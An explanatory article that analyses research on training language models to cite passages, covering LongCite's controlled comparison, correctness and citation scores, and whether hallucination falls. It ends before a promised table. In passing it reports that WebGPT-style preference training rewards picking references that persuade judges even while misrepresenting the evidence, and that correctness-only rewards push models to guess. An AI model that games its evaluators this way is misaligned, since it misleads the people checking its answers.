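# Does training a language model to cite its sources reduce hallucination and even out its use of a long context?

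## What are attributed answers, and how is a model trained on them?

An attributed answer is a language model's reply in which statements have citations to particular passages of a text supplied with the question. The text may be a contract, a government report or a set of web pages, and the citations let a reader check a statement without reading the whole text. Developers can get such answers by asking an ordinary model for citations or by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on example answers that contain citations. This fine-tuning teaches the citation format, but it is harder to test whether the training also makes answers follow the text more closely and draw on a long text more evenly.

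### Tokens, context and next-token training

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

$$p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each token can therefore depend on any earlier token but not on later ones.

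The first stage of training adjusts a model's weights over a vast amount of text so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually came next. In the process, the weights also come to store a good deal of factual knowledge. The context, meaning the text given along with a question, is supplied later, as tokens placed before the answer in the same sequence, and can be tens of thousands of tokens long. The model can draw on both its weights and its context, and an ordinary answer doesn't show which one a statement came from.

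### Two things called hallucination

Researchers first used the word "hallucination" for output that the input didn't support. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word later came to include fluent content that is factually false. Both meanings are still in use, and they refer to different errors.

In the wider sense of hallucination, a model gives a wrong answer without having been shown any document. For example, when asked for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, a model answers 28.0, but the right figure is 24.8. The example comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on 6,000 factual questions without context or tools. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it answered partly right or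 declined to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in November 2026, puts this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Each model therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get fully right.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the narrower sense with an imagined document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where they took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but contradicts the document.

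Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference formally. Let $R$ be the reference text, $a$ the answer and $c$ any single claim in it. The symbol $\models$ means "provides sufficient evidence for", $\neg$ means "not", and each function equals 1 when the answer counts as a hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = \mathbf{1}[\exists c \in a : R \not\models c]$$

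$$y_{\text{fact}} = \mathbf{1}[\exists c \in a : R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ (c \text{ is specific and false})]$$

A true detail that the reference leaves out fails the first test but passes the second. Valjakka and colleagues object to using the first test in benchmarks meant to measure truth, because it marks correct additions as errors, but they accept it for tasks that tie the answer to given evidence. Answering from a long document is such a task, so the concern here is any statement that the context does not support, even if it is true.

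### The first systems that cited

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer from them. They trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations and then on human judgements of which of two answers was better. The references were mainly meant to let the judges check claims against quotations without doing their own research. People preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues warn that this procedure gives a model an incentive to pick references that judges will find convincing, even where they misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

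GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion weights, followed a few months later and backs its answer with a word-for-word quotation. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues had raters judge whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to support it. On a filtered set of short factual questions, 80% of the best system's answers passed both tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, 59.3% of answers were supported and plausible, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues attribute part of this problem to the format, since the system can't support a true answer with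 a quotation if no page says that the drink doesn't make wings grow.

Conversely, an answer can be correct but poorly supported by the passages it cites. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first benchmark to score citations automatically, alongside fluency and correctness. In one comparison, the researchers had ChatGPT answer from memory and then attached the best-matching passages. These answers contained 38.3% of the expected short answers, against 40.4% when ChatGPT was given the passages before answering. But the cited passages fully supported only 26.7% of the statements, against 73.6% when ChatGPT had the passages first.

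Gao and colleagues hoped that citing would improve answers as well as help readers check them. They wrote that text that follows its cited passages "has the promise to improve correctness and alleviate hallucination". They prompted existing models rather than training them to cite, and the datasets they used had no example citations to train on. Nine studies have reused their benchmark, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field.

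### One answer in two forms

A made-up case shows what training on citations involves. The context is a history of a harbour, 600 sentences long and with every sentence numbered. The question is when the lighthouse opened and why it closed. The same answer can serve as a training target in either of two forms:

| Form | Text that the model learns to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | The lighthouse opened in 1871. It closed in 1934 because the channel had silted up. |
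| Attributed answer | The lighthouse opened in 1871. (14–14) It closed in 1934 because the channel had silted up. (402–403) |

The second row follows the format of *LongCite* (2024), by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, with parentheses in place of the original markers. The real data has one pair of markers around each statement and its citation, and a second pair around just the citation. A citation can be empty, as it should be for a sentence that only introduces a list.

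Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce such a target token by token. Following the notation of Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, let $C$ be the context, $Q$ the question, $r_1, \dots, r_S$ the statements and $e_1, \dots, e_S$ their citations. Leaving aside any weighting between examples, plain-answer training minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

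The log-probability of a statement is just the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For the attributed answer, let $h_i$ be everything that stands ahead of statement $i$: the context, the question, and the earlier statements, each followed by its citation. The loss becomes:

$$L_{\text{cited}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} \Big[ \log p_\theta(r_i \mid h_i) + \log p_\theta(e_i \mid h_i, r_i) \Big]$$

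The second term in the bracket is new. In the harbour example, it covers the numbers 14, 14, 402 and 403, as well as the markers if they are counted as part of the citation. Suppose the model cannot tell which of the 600 sentences contains the opening date and gives each the same probability. The loss on the first number is then $\ln 600$, or about 6.4. If the model gives sentence 14 a probability of 0.9, that loss falls to about 0.1. So this part of the loss is low only when the model can identify the place in the context that the example cites.

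The first term also changes, even though the statements are worded the same, because from the second statement on, the model predicts them with the earlier citations in its context. The input differs too. The model needs numbered sentences to cite, and the LongCite examples open with an instruction to cite, which Zhang and colleagues removed from the plain version along with the citations.

### The statement comes before its citation

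In this format the model writes a statement, then its citation, then the next statement. Each token depends only on what precedes it, so the citation "14–14" can affect the sentence about 1934, which comes after it, but not the sentence about 1871, which comes before. If an answer has only one statement, its citation therefore cannot directly affect the wording.

Training could affect the statements indirectly, because the citation terms in the loss adjust the same weights that produce them. Practice at locating sentences could in principle change how the model uses the context even before it cites anything. If citation training improves the first statement of an answer, the cause must be this change or the altered input, since the citation comes after the statement.

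GopherCite has the same order. Menick and colleagues write it as a product of two probabilities, with $c$ for the retrieved documents:

$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid \text{question}, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, c)\; P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, \text{question}, c)$$

In one method, the model writes its answer first and then supplies a quotation to support it. The paper on this method states that nothing in it guarantees that the quotation reflects why the model gave the answer. WebGPT collects quotations first, while browsing, and then writes its reply from the question and the quotations together, so each quotation can influence every sentence. Results from models that answer first may not apply to models that collect quotations first.

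### Two meanings of "training only on correctness"

People sometimes contrast citation training with training "only on correctness", a phrase that covers two different procedures. One is the plain-answer training above, which never checks whether anything is correct. The model learns to imitate example answers, which are only as accurate as the person or model that wrote them. This training is also not a neutral baseline, since Bang and colleagues point to earlier evidence that fine-tuning on facts new to a model can encourage hallucination.

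The other is correctness-only reinforcement learning. Here the model writes its own answer $y$ to an input $x$, a scorer gives it a reward $r(x,y)$, and training raises the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The reward might be 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. This requires no example answer, and the model earns the same reward whether it gets the right answer from the context, from its weights or by a lucky guess. Jackson and colleagues criticise tests that score answers in this way, because answering can raise a model's score but never lower it. The same is true of a training reward. If a model has probability $q$ of being right, its expected reward is $q$ for answering and 0 for abstaining, so it should always answer. If a wrong answer earns $-1$ instead, the expected reward for answering is $2q - 1$, and the model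 should answer only when $q$ exceeds one half.

WebGPT and GopherCite both used reinforcement learning, but neither rewarded correctness alone. Their rewards came from models trained on the preferences of people who saw the evidence. GopherCite shows how much the training method can matter when all the models compared give citations. On 115 short factual questions, the model's first answer was supported and plausible 50.4% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 60.9% after reinforcement learning. When a reward model chose the best of 64 answers, the supervised model did better, at 80.0% compared with 74.8%. These figures have wide margins of error, six to eight points either way. Comparing a model fine-tuned on citations with one rewarded for correct answers changes both the training method and the use of citations, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

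LongCite avoids that problem by comparing two fine-tuned models, one trained on answers with citations and the other on plain answers, so its findings don't apply directly to correctness-only reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues claim that citation training reduces hallucination, meaning that the model's answers contain fewer statements the context does not support. They also claim that it makes the model use a long context more evenly, while the model trained on plain answers relies too much on the opening part.

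## What did the LongCite experiment compare, and what did it find?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether citations in training examples make a difference. They had a large model write tens of thousands of questions about long documents, with answers that cite the relevant sentences, at a cost of about 44 US cents per example. They then fine-tuned two pairs of smaller models, training one model in each pair on the examples with citations and the other on the same examples without them.

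### How a large model wrote the examples

The large model was GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The documents came from the text used in GLM-4's own first stage of training. They include books, encyclopedia articles, academic papers and computer code, mostly in English and Chinese, and run from 256 to 128,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues call their procedure CoF, short for "coarse to fine". It has four steps:

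1. GLM-4 reads a document and writes a question about it, then answers the question in a separate request. The prompts ask for different kinds of task, such as summarising, extracting information and combining several facts.
2. Software cuts the document into chunks of 128 tokens and searches for the chunks closest in meaning to each sentence of the answer. GLM-4 receives these chunks along with the question and answer, divides the answer into statements and attaches chunk numbers to them.
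3. GLM-4 rereads each cited chunk together with the chunks before and after it, and picks out the sentences that support the statement. If it finds none, it reports that.
4. Software discards the example if fewer than 20% of the answer's statements have a citation.

The search keeps at most ten chunks for each sentence of the answer and about 40 in total, or roughly 5,000 tokens. The average document in the finished data has about 27,000 tokens. GLM-4 therefore looks for support in only part of a typical document, and it can't cite a passage the search missed.

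GLM-4 also finishes each answer before it looks for citations. Zhang and colleagues chose this order because answering and citing at the same time may make the answer worse. As with GopherCite's quotations, a citation added afterward does not necessarily show what GLM-4 relied on to write the answer.

The 20% rule is meant to filter out answers from memory. If hardly any statements have citations, GLM-4 probably drew on its weights instead of the document. The threshold is lenient, since the average answer in the data has ten statements and needs citations for only two of them to pass. About 50,000 documents yielded 44,600 examples that passed.

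### Two models and their controls

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, also from Zhipu AI, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, two models whose weights anyone can download. They have about nine and eight billion weights, respectively, and accept up to 128,000 tokens. Both were base models, which have had the first stage of training but not the fine-tuning that makes a chat assistant. The versions trained on attributed answers are LongCite-9B and LongCite-8B.

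The controls, LongSFT-9B and LongSFT-8B, started from the same base models and were trained on the plain versions of the same examples. All four models trained for 4,000 steps, or about two passes through the data, with the same batch size and learning rate. Both the controls and the LongCite models learned only from answers that had passed the 20% rule, so the rule can't explain a difference between them.

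Zhang and colleagues mixed 76,000 short conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT, into the LongCite models' training data to preserve general abilities. They don't mention whether the control models were trained on these conversations too.

Each model answered the test questions in the format it was trained on. The LongCite models received numbered sentences and an instruction to cite, and software removed the citations before scoring. The LongSFT models received only the document and the question. A gain for the LongCite models could therefore come from the training, from writing citations during the test, or from both.

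### Correctness on five sets of questions

The test, LongBench-Cite, has 1,000 questions from existing collections. Most of the contexts are shorter than the training documents, averaging between about 4,600 words and 16,000 Chinese characters. Only LongBench-Chat, which has just 50 questions, has much longer contexts.

OpenAI's GPT-4o grades each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. For most questions it gives a 1 for a wrong answer, a 2 for a partly correct one and a 3 for one that is correct and comprehensive. Summaries get a grade from 1 to 5, and LongBench-Chat answers a grade from 1 to 10. The software then converts the grades to a 100-point scale. The table gives the results that Zhang and colleagues published:

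| Test set | Questions | LongSFT-8B | LongCite-8B | LongSFT-9B | LongCite-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Chat (mixed real-world requests) | 50 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 64.6 | 67.6 |
| MultiFieldQA (questions on one document) | 350 | 83.6 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several Wikipedia articles) | 200 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 67.5 | 71.8 |
| DuReader (Chinese web search results) | 200 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
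| GovReport (summaries of government reports) | 200 | 54.4 | 63.0 | 46.4 | 59.6 |
| Average of the five sets | 1,000 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 65.6 | 70.4 |

The LongCite model scores higher than its control in every row. The average gain is 4.1 points for the 8B pair and 4.8 for the 9B pair.

Some of these gains come from very few answers. The published scores are consistent with converting grades of 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 50 and 100. On that scale, the 8B pair's gain on HotpotQA equals a net seven of 200 answers moving up one grade. On LongBench-Chat, where a grade of 7 becomes 70, the same pair's gain is a total of two grade points across 50 answers.

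GovReport, the summarization set, contributes far more to the gains than any other set. It accounts for 8.6 of the 20.4 points the 8B pair gains across all five sets (about 42%), and 13.2 of the 24.0 points the 9B pair gains (55%). Without GovReport, the average gain falls to about 3.0 points for the 8B pair and 2.7 for the 9B pair.

A summary can score higher without containing fewer unsupported statements. The grading instructions for GovReport cover correctness, coherence and comprehensiveness, so a summary that leaves out half the report loses marks even if every sentence in it is accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain on summaries to broader use of the document.

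The 9B control is also weak at this task. GLM-4-9B-chat, the ordinary chat version that Zhipu AI made from the same base model, scored 61.6 on GovReport without citations, 15.2 points above LongSFT-9B and slightly above LongCite-9B. Over all five sets, the chat version averaged 70.8, compared with 70.4 for LongCite-9B, which was trained to cite, and 65.6 for LongSFT-9B, which was trained on the same material with plain answers. Zhang and colleagues take the similar averages of the chat version and LongCite-9B as a sign that their automatically written questions and answers are sound. But LongCite-9B's average gain of 4.8 points is measured against LongSFT-9B, an unusually poor summariser.

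### What it costs to ask an untrained model for citations

Asking an ordinary model for citations takes just an instruction and one worked example in the prompt. To see what this does to the answers, Zhang and colleagues divide a model's correctness when it cites by its correctness when it answers plainly. They call the result the correctness ratio:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{LQA}}} \times 100\%$$

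Here $C$ is the score with citations and $C_{\text{LQA}}$ the score for plain long-context question answering. The seven models they prompted in this way all had average ratios below 100%. GPT-4o fell from 78.2 to 69.4, or 88% of its plain score. Taking each model on each test set separately, citing lowered the score in 29 of 35 cases, and it lowered the GovReport score of every model. The table adds some results from later work:

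| Model | Plain | Citing by prompt | Ratio | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 69.4 | 88% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78.3 | 77.6 | 99% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 70.8 | 62.3 | 88% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.2 | 52.1 | 86% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.9 | 63.3 | 92% | Chuang and colleagues |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the models' earlier fine-tuning, which contained few answers in this form. Their control fits that explanation. When they prompted LongSFT-9B to cite on LongBench-Chat, its correctness fell from 64.6 to 57.4, and it either got the citation format wrong or gave no citations.

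The drop is smaller for some newer models. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, reports ratios of 101% for Qwen3-8B and 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 90% for the older Qwen2.5-7B. The two newer models still cite less accurately than LongCite-8B.

After citation training, the published ratios rise to 107% for LongCite-8B and 109% for LongCite-9B. These aren't quite comparable with GPT-4o's 88%, because their denominator is the score of a different model, the LongSFT control. Dividing by the ordinary chat version's score without citations gives a fairer measure of how citing affects the score. That ratio is 99% for LongCite-9B and 101% for LongCite-8B. The 8B figure uses scores that Chuang and colleagues obtained for both LongCite-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. So the training removed the penalty for citing, and this finding doesn't depend on how good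 the LongSFT controls were.

Training on attributed answers does not always have this effect. Chuang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 11,000 of its own answers, to which an automatic method had added citations. Its score when citing rose only from 63.3 to 64.6, still well below the 68.9 it reached without citations. It might matter that there were fewer examples than in LongCite, or that the model learned from its own answers instead of GLM-4's.

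### How good the citations are

The training had a much larger effect on the citations than on the answers. Zhang and colleagues score citations with GPT-4o in two ways. For citation recall, GPT-4o reads a statement with everything it cites and gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A statement without a citation gets 1 point if it needs none, as with an introductory sentence, and 0 otherwise. For citation precision, GPT-4o checks each citation separately and counts it if the cited text supports at least part of the statement. With $R$ for recall and $P$ for precision, each averaged over an answer, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

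$$\text{citation F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

LongCite-8B averaged 72.0 and LongCite-9B 69.2. Among the models that were only prompted to cite, Claude 3 Sonnet scored highest at 67.2, and GPT-4o scored 65.6. The ordinary chat versions of the two small models scored 19.7 and 27.2. The LongCite models also cite shorter passages. Those cited by LongCite-8B average 85 tokens, compared with 220 for GPT-4o, so a reader has less text to check.

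To check GPT-4o's citation grades, five students graded by hand 1,064 statements and 909 citations from the answers of GLM-4 and both LongCite models on LongBench-Chat. They agreed with GPT-4o on 75.0% of recall judgements and 88.8% of precision judgements, and they ranked the three models in the same order. They were more generous than GPT-4o, giving LongCite-8B an F1 of 82.6 where GPT-4o gave 67.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to pronouns in the cited passages, which can confuse the automatic judge. LongCite includes no similar check of the correctness grades, on which the comparison with LongSFT depends. Zhang's team relies instead on earlier evidence that such grades agree with human ones.

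More accurate citations did not clearly make answers more correct. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version of LongCite-9B without the 20% rule, citation F1 on LongBench-Chat fell from 63.6 to 61.2, but correctness fell only from 67.6 to 67.4. Another version, trained on citations added by a simpler procedure, had an F1 of only 50.1, but its correctness was 66.8, still above LongSFT-9B's 64.6. These tests are weak because they use only 50 questions, but they suggest that the gain in correctness doesn't depend much on how accurate the training citations are.

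Among LongCite-9B's answers, the more correct ones tend to have better citations. Zhang and colleagues describe this as correctness and citation quality promoting each other. Differences in question difficulty would produce the same pattern, since a model is more likely both to answer an easy question correctly and to find the right sentence to cite.

### The evidence on hallucination

None of the scores so far measures how often the models hallucinate. GPT-4o grades correctness without access to the document, so it can't check whether a detail missing from the reference answer is in the document or invented. Citation recall checks an answer only against the passages it cites, so it can't be used on LongSFT's answers, which have no citations. Even for LongCite, low recall may mean that the model cited the wrong sentence for a statement that the document supports elsewhere.

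Zhang and colleagues instead read answers from LongCite-9B and LongSFT-9B side by side. They concluded that citation training makes the model better at finding evidence and so helps to prevent hallucination. They print one example, but don't say how many answers they checked for this comparison or how many unsupported statements they found from either model.

The question in that example is whether Duke Energy, a power company, and Affiliated Managers Group, an investment firm, are both based in Massachusetts. The document places Duke Energy's headquarters in Charlotte, North Carolina, and lists offices of Affiliated Managers Group in Florida, Massachusetts, Connecticut and London. LongSFT-9B attributed all of these offices to Duke Energy as well, and answered that both companies have an office in Massachusetts. LongCite-9B placed Duke Energy in Charlotte, cited the right sentence for each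 company, and answered that only Affiliated Managers Group is based in Massachusetts.

LongSFT-9B clearly made an unsupported statement here, but it is harder to say whether citation training prevented the same mistake in LongCite-9B. LongCite-9B gave both companies' locations in the first statement of its answer, so its citations can't have guided that statement. The training may have made the model better at keeping the two companies apart, or the numbered sentences and the instruction to cite may have helped. The difference may also be chance, because two models with similar scores will each get some questions right that the other gets wrong.

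In another pair of answers in the appendix, printed to illustrate context use, LongCite-9B makes a mistake. Summarising a report on purchases by the US Department of Homeland Security, it writes that 10 of 28 programs were on track and that "the remaining 14" were not. LongSFT-9B gives the total as 24, and its figures add up. Like the Duke Energy case, this is a single example, and a few chosen examples can't settle which model hallucinates less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models may still make things up or cite the wrong passage.

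The claim about hallucination has also become less prominent. The abstract of the 2024 preprint included it, along with the claim about more even context use. When Zhang and colleagues published LongCite in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025, they claimed in the abstract only that the training improves correctness compared with plain-answer training. The other two claims remain in the introduction, results and appendix. Of the three, only correctness has a score for both LongCite and its control.

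### A second run of LongCite-8B

Chuang and colleagues used LongCite-8B as the starting point for their own method of improving citations, and retested it on the same questions. It scored 69.6 for correctness, compared with the published 71.7. They didn't retest LongSFT-8B, but compared the new score with its published 67.6. That puts LongCite-8B 2.0 points ahead, about half the original 4.1, and they call the two models' correctness "similar".

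| Test set | LongSFT-8B, published | LongCite-8B, published | LongCite-8B, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Chat | 68.6 | 69.0 | 67.6 |
| MultiFieldQA | 83.6 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| HotpotQA | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.3 |
| DuReader | 62.3 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| GovReport | 54.4 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| Average | 67.6 | 71.7 | 69.6 |

LongCite-8B now falls behind on LongBench-Chat and is almost level on HotpotQA. The differences add up to a net gain of 10.1 points, of which 6.0 come from GovReport. The average gain on the other four sets is only about one point. The citation result, by contrast, held up well, with an F1 of 73.8 in the second run against 72.0 in the first. Further training by Chuang and colleagues raised the F1 to 77.9 but left correctness at 69.8, which is more evidence that citations can improve without the answers improving.

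The halved gain comes from comparing one laboratory's score with another's, so it is not a clean replication. When answering plainly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 60.2 in tests by Zhang and colleagues and 68.9 in tests by Chuang and colleagues. That 8.7-point difference is about twice the gain that citation training is supposed to bring. On DuReader alone, the model scored 39.4 and 62.8 in the two sets of tests. The cause is unclear, but different settings for generating answers or a change in the judge could have contributed. LongSFT-8B might also score differently if it were retested under the new conditions.

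*Reading Citations from Attention* doesn't help decide between the two runs. Its average correctness scores for LongCite-8B are the same as those Zhang's team published, which suggests they were copied rather than measured again.

### How much of the gain could be chance

Zhang and colleagues report their correctness scores without error bars. Several things could shift a score by chance: the selection of test questions, the tokens the model happens to pick, the grades GPT-4o happens to give, and the course of the training run. A rough calculation can cover all of these except the training run. Let $s$ be the standard deviation, from question to question, of the difference between two models' scores, and $n_d$ the number of questions in test set $d$. If $s$ is the same for every set, the standard error of the average gain is:

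$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{s^2}{n_d}}$$

The published averages aren't enough to calculate $s$, so it has to be guessed. Suppose two models get the same grade on 54% of questions, grades one step apart on 40%, and grades two steps apart on 6%. On a scale of 0, 50 and 100, this makes $s$ about 40 points. The standard error is then about 1.6 points, and the 95% margin of error is about three points either way. The published gains of 4.1 and 4.8 points exceed this margin, but the gain of 2.0 points from the second run does not. For a single set of 200 questions, the margin is about 5.5 points, which is more than either pair gained on HotpotQA.

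Both LongCite models beat their controls on all five test sets, which suggests a real gain, since this would be unlikely if the training made no difference. However, the ten comparisons are not independent, because both pairs of models learned from the same examples and answered the same questions.

Some of the margin could come from chance differences between training runs. Zhang and colleagues report one LongCite model and one LongSFT model for each base model. Retraining LongCite-8B on the same examples in a different order would probably change its score somewhat, but the published results don't show by how much.

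## Do other experiments find fewer unsupported statements after citation training?

Researchers have trained several other models to cite, but the studies use different comparisons. In the most informative experiments, as in LongCite, researchers train two copies of a model on similar answers, one with citations and one without. More often, they compare a model trained to cite with the same model before training. Any improvement then reflects everything the training taught, including the style of the answers and the choice of examples. Some studies only observe that models that cite better also hallucinate less.

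The experiments that report fewer unsupported statements all lack a control that answers without citations. Two later studies include one, but they measure correctness rather than unsupported statements, and they reach opposite results.

### Training with and without citations

In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SynSciQA++, a set of machine-generated answers with citations. They also trained a version without citations and compared the two on Gao and colleagues' ALCE benchmark. Answers from the model trained with citations were less correct, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found with LongCite.

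Yu and colleagues suspect that citation markers disrupt the writing patterns a model learned in its first stage of training. A marker such as "[2]" is a generic symbol to the model, with no link to the content of the second passage. Their method replaces the marker's internal representation with an average over the tokens of the cited passage, and adds terms to the loss that make later sentences draw on earlier citations. Average correctness on ALCE was 24.3, compared with 22.1 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and citation F1 was 53.2, compared with 32.8. On ASQA, one of ALCE's three datasets, correctness rose from 41.2 to 48.8, but fell to 40.9 when they restored the ordinary markers and kept the rest of the method.

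This result is hard to compare with LongCite's. Yu and colleagues report the drop in correctness only in a chart and don't describe how they prepared the citation-free training answers. Their models read a few short passages and cited them whole, while the LongCite models cite sentences in long documents. Yu and colleagues also didn't score how well the passages supported the plain model's answers, so those answers may have contained more unsupported statements even though they were more correct.

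Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LongFaith*, found a small gain from citations. They took 2,000 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote step-by-step reasoning for each question, with the relevant passages and the correct answer in its prompt. It did this once with an instruction to cite the passages and once without. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of reasoning, then tested both copies on 500 questions from each of three datasets. The table shows the percentage of final answers that exactly matched the expected one:

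| Test set | Trained with citations | Trained without | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 40.6 | 40.2 | 2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 55.4 | 51.8 | 18 |
| HotpotQA | 53.6 | 52.0 | 8 |

The gain is 28 questions out of 1,500, or 1.9 percentage points. If one model was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.3 points, so chance could explain the difference. On MuSiQue, the model trained with citations scored higher on questions that need two facts (44.1 to 41.7), but lower on the harder questions that need three (37.7 to 39.6) or four (35.9 to 37.0).

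This control is also looser than LongCite's, which kept the answers' wording the same. Qwen wrote the two sets of reasoning separately, so they may differ in more than their citations.

*LongFaith* also shows how a comparison with an untrained model can mislead. Its exact-match score considers only the words after "The answer is". On MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 19.0 when Yang and colleagues only prompted it to cite, and 40.6 after training. They also checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the reply. By that measure, the untrained model scored 64.2, and a model trained on similar examples written by GPT-4o mini scored 62.8. Yang and colleagues point out that the looser measure favours rambling replies. Still, much of the apparent improvement seems to come from learning to put the answer in the expected place.

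Yang and colleagues use "faithful" to describe how they built their training data. They don't count unsupported statements in the trained models' answers, so their comparison can't show whether citations reduced such statements.

### Citation training compared with prompting

Earlier work did measure support, but without a plain-answer control. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced AGREE, a training method developed at Google. Ye and colleagues had a model write several answers to each of 4,500 questions, using retrieved passages. An entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text supports another, then matched each sentence with the passage that best supported it. The researchers kept the best-supported answer to each question, added the citations and fine-tuned the model on the results.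 They also taught the model to list any sentences it could not support.

They compared the trained model with the original, which they prompted with a few worked examples of cited answers. Averaged over five datasets, citation recall rose from 33 to 57 for text-bison, then a commercial Google model, and from 28 to 43 for Llama-2-13B. Correctness changed much less. Of the eight scores for it, five moved by half a point or less, two rose by just over two points and one fell by 3.9.

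Part of the rise in recall may come from fewer unsupported statements. When Ye and colleagues read the prompted models' answers, they found details that weren't in the passages, citations in the wrong position, and citations to related passages that didn't support the statement. All three lower recall, but only the added details are hallucinations in the sense used here. The paper doesn't report how much each contributed.

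Even a real drop in unsupported statements might have little to do with citations. The model learned from the best-supported of its own answers, and training on those answers without the citations might also have helped. The same entailment classifier both selected the training answers and scored the results, so the model may have learned to write sentences that this classifier labels as supported.

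After training, AGREE also uses missing citations to improve answers. When the model lists a sentence as unsupported, software searches for passages about it and has the model write a new answer, with up to four attempts. For Llama-2-13B on ASQA, this raised citation recall from 50.2 to 64.0 and correctness from 35.7 to 39.4. Some of the gain probably comes from reading more passages, since the software searches again even if the model lists nothing.

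*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes FRONT, which trains a model to pick out supporting quotations first and then use them to guide its answer, the reverse of LongCite's order. When Yu and colleagues later tested FRONT on Llama-3-8B, it raised average citation F1 on ALCE from 35.3 to 50.3 compared with a simple prompt to cite, but lowered average correctness from 22.1 to 20.7. Correctness rose by 4.2 points on ASQA but fell from 18.6 to 9.5 on QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers. Listing fewer answers would cause this kind of drop and would also leave fewer statements to support.

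Citation training doesn't always improve citations, either. In the same tests, ordinary fine-tuning on SynSciQA++ gave an average citation F1 of 32.8, below the 35.3 from prompting alone.

Later methods add more steps to the training. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), by a different team, scores several aspects of cited answers and selects the best ones as training data, according to Yu and colleagues. *FineRef* (2026) teaches a model to write an answer, then find and correct mismatched or irrelevant citations. It reports gains in citation quality and correctness. The selection or self-correction could explain improvements from such methods, so comparing the full method with an untrained model can't isolate the effect of citing.

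### A hallucination rate of zero in English and Hindi

The most striking result comes from Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, which has "Reducing Hallucination to Zero" in its subtitle. The method, XKD-Dial, trains chat models to answer in English or Hindi from numbered passages and cite them. Pandya applied it to six open models with 250 million to 7 billion weights.

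The training has four stages. The models first learn to translate between English and Hindi, and then train on English conversations with citations. The third stage mixes English and Hindi conversations, and the fourth uses reinforcement learning that rewards supported statements and correct citations. The conversations come from three existing datasets and were machine-translated into Hindi. There are 135,000 training examples and 7,500 test examples.

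The table gives two automatic scores for both languages combined. FactScore measures whether a reply is consistent with the passages, according to an entailment classifier. Higher scores are better.

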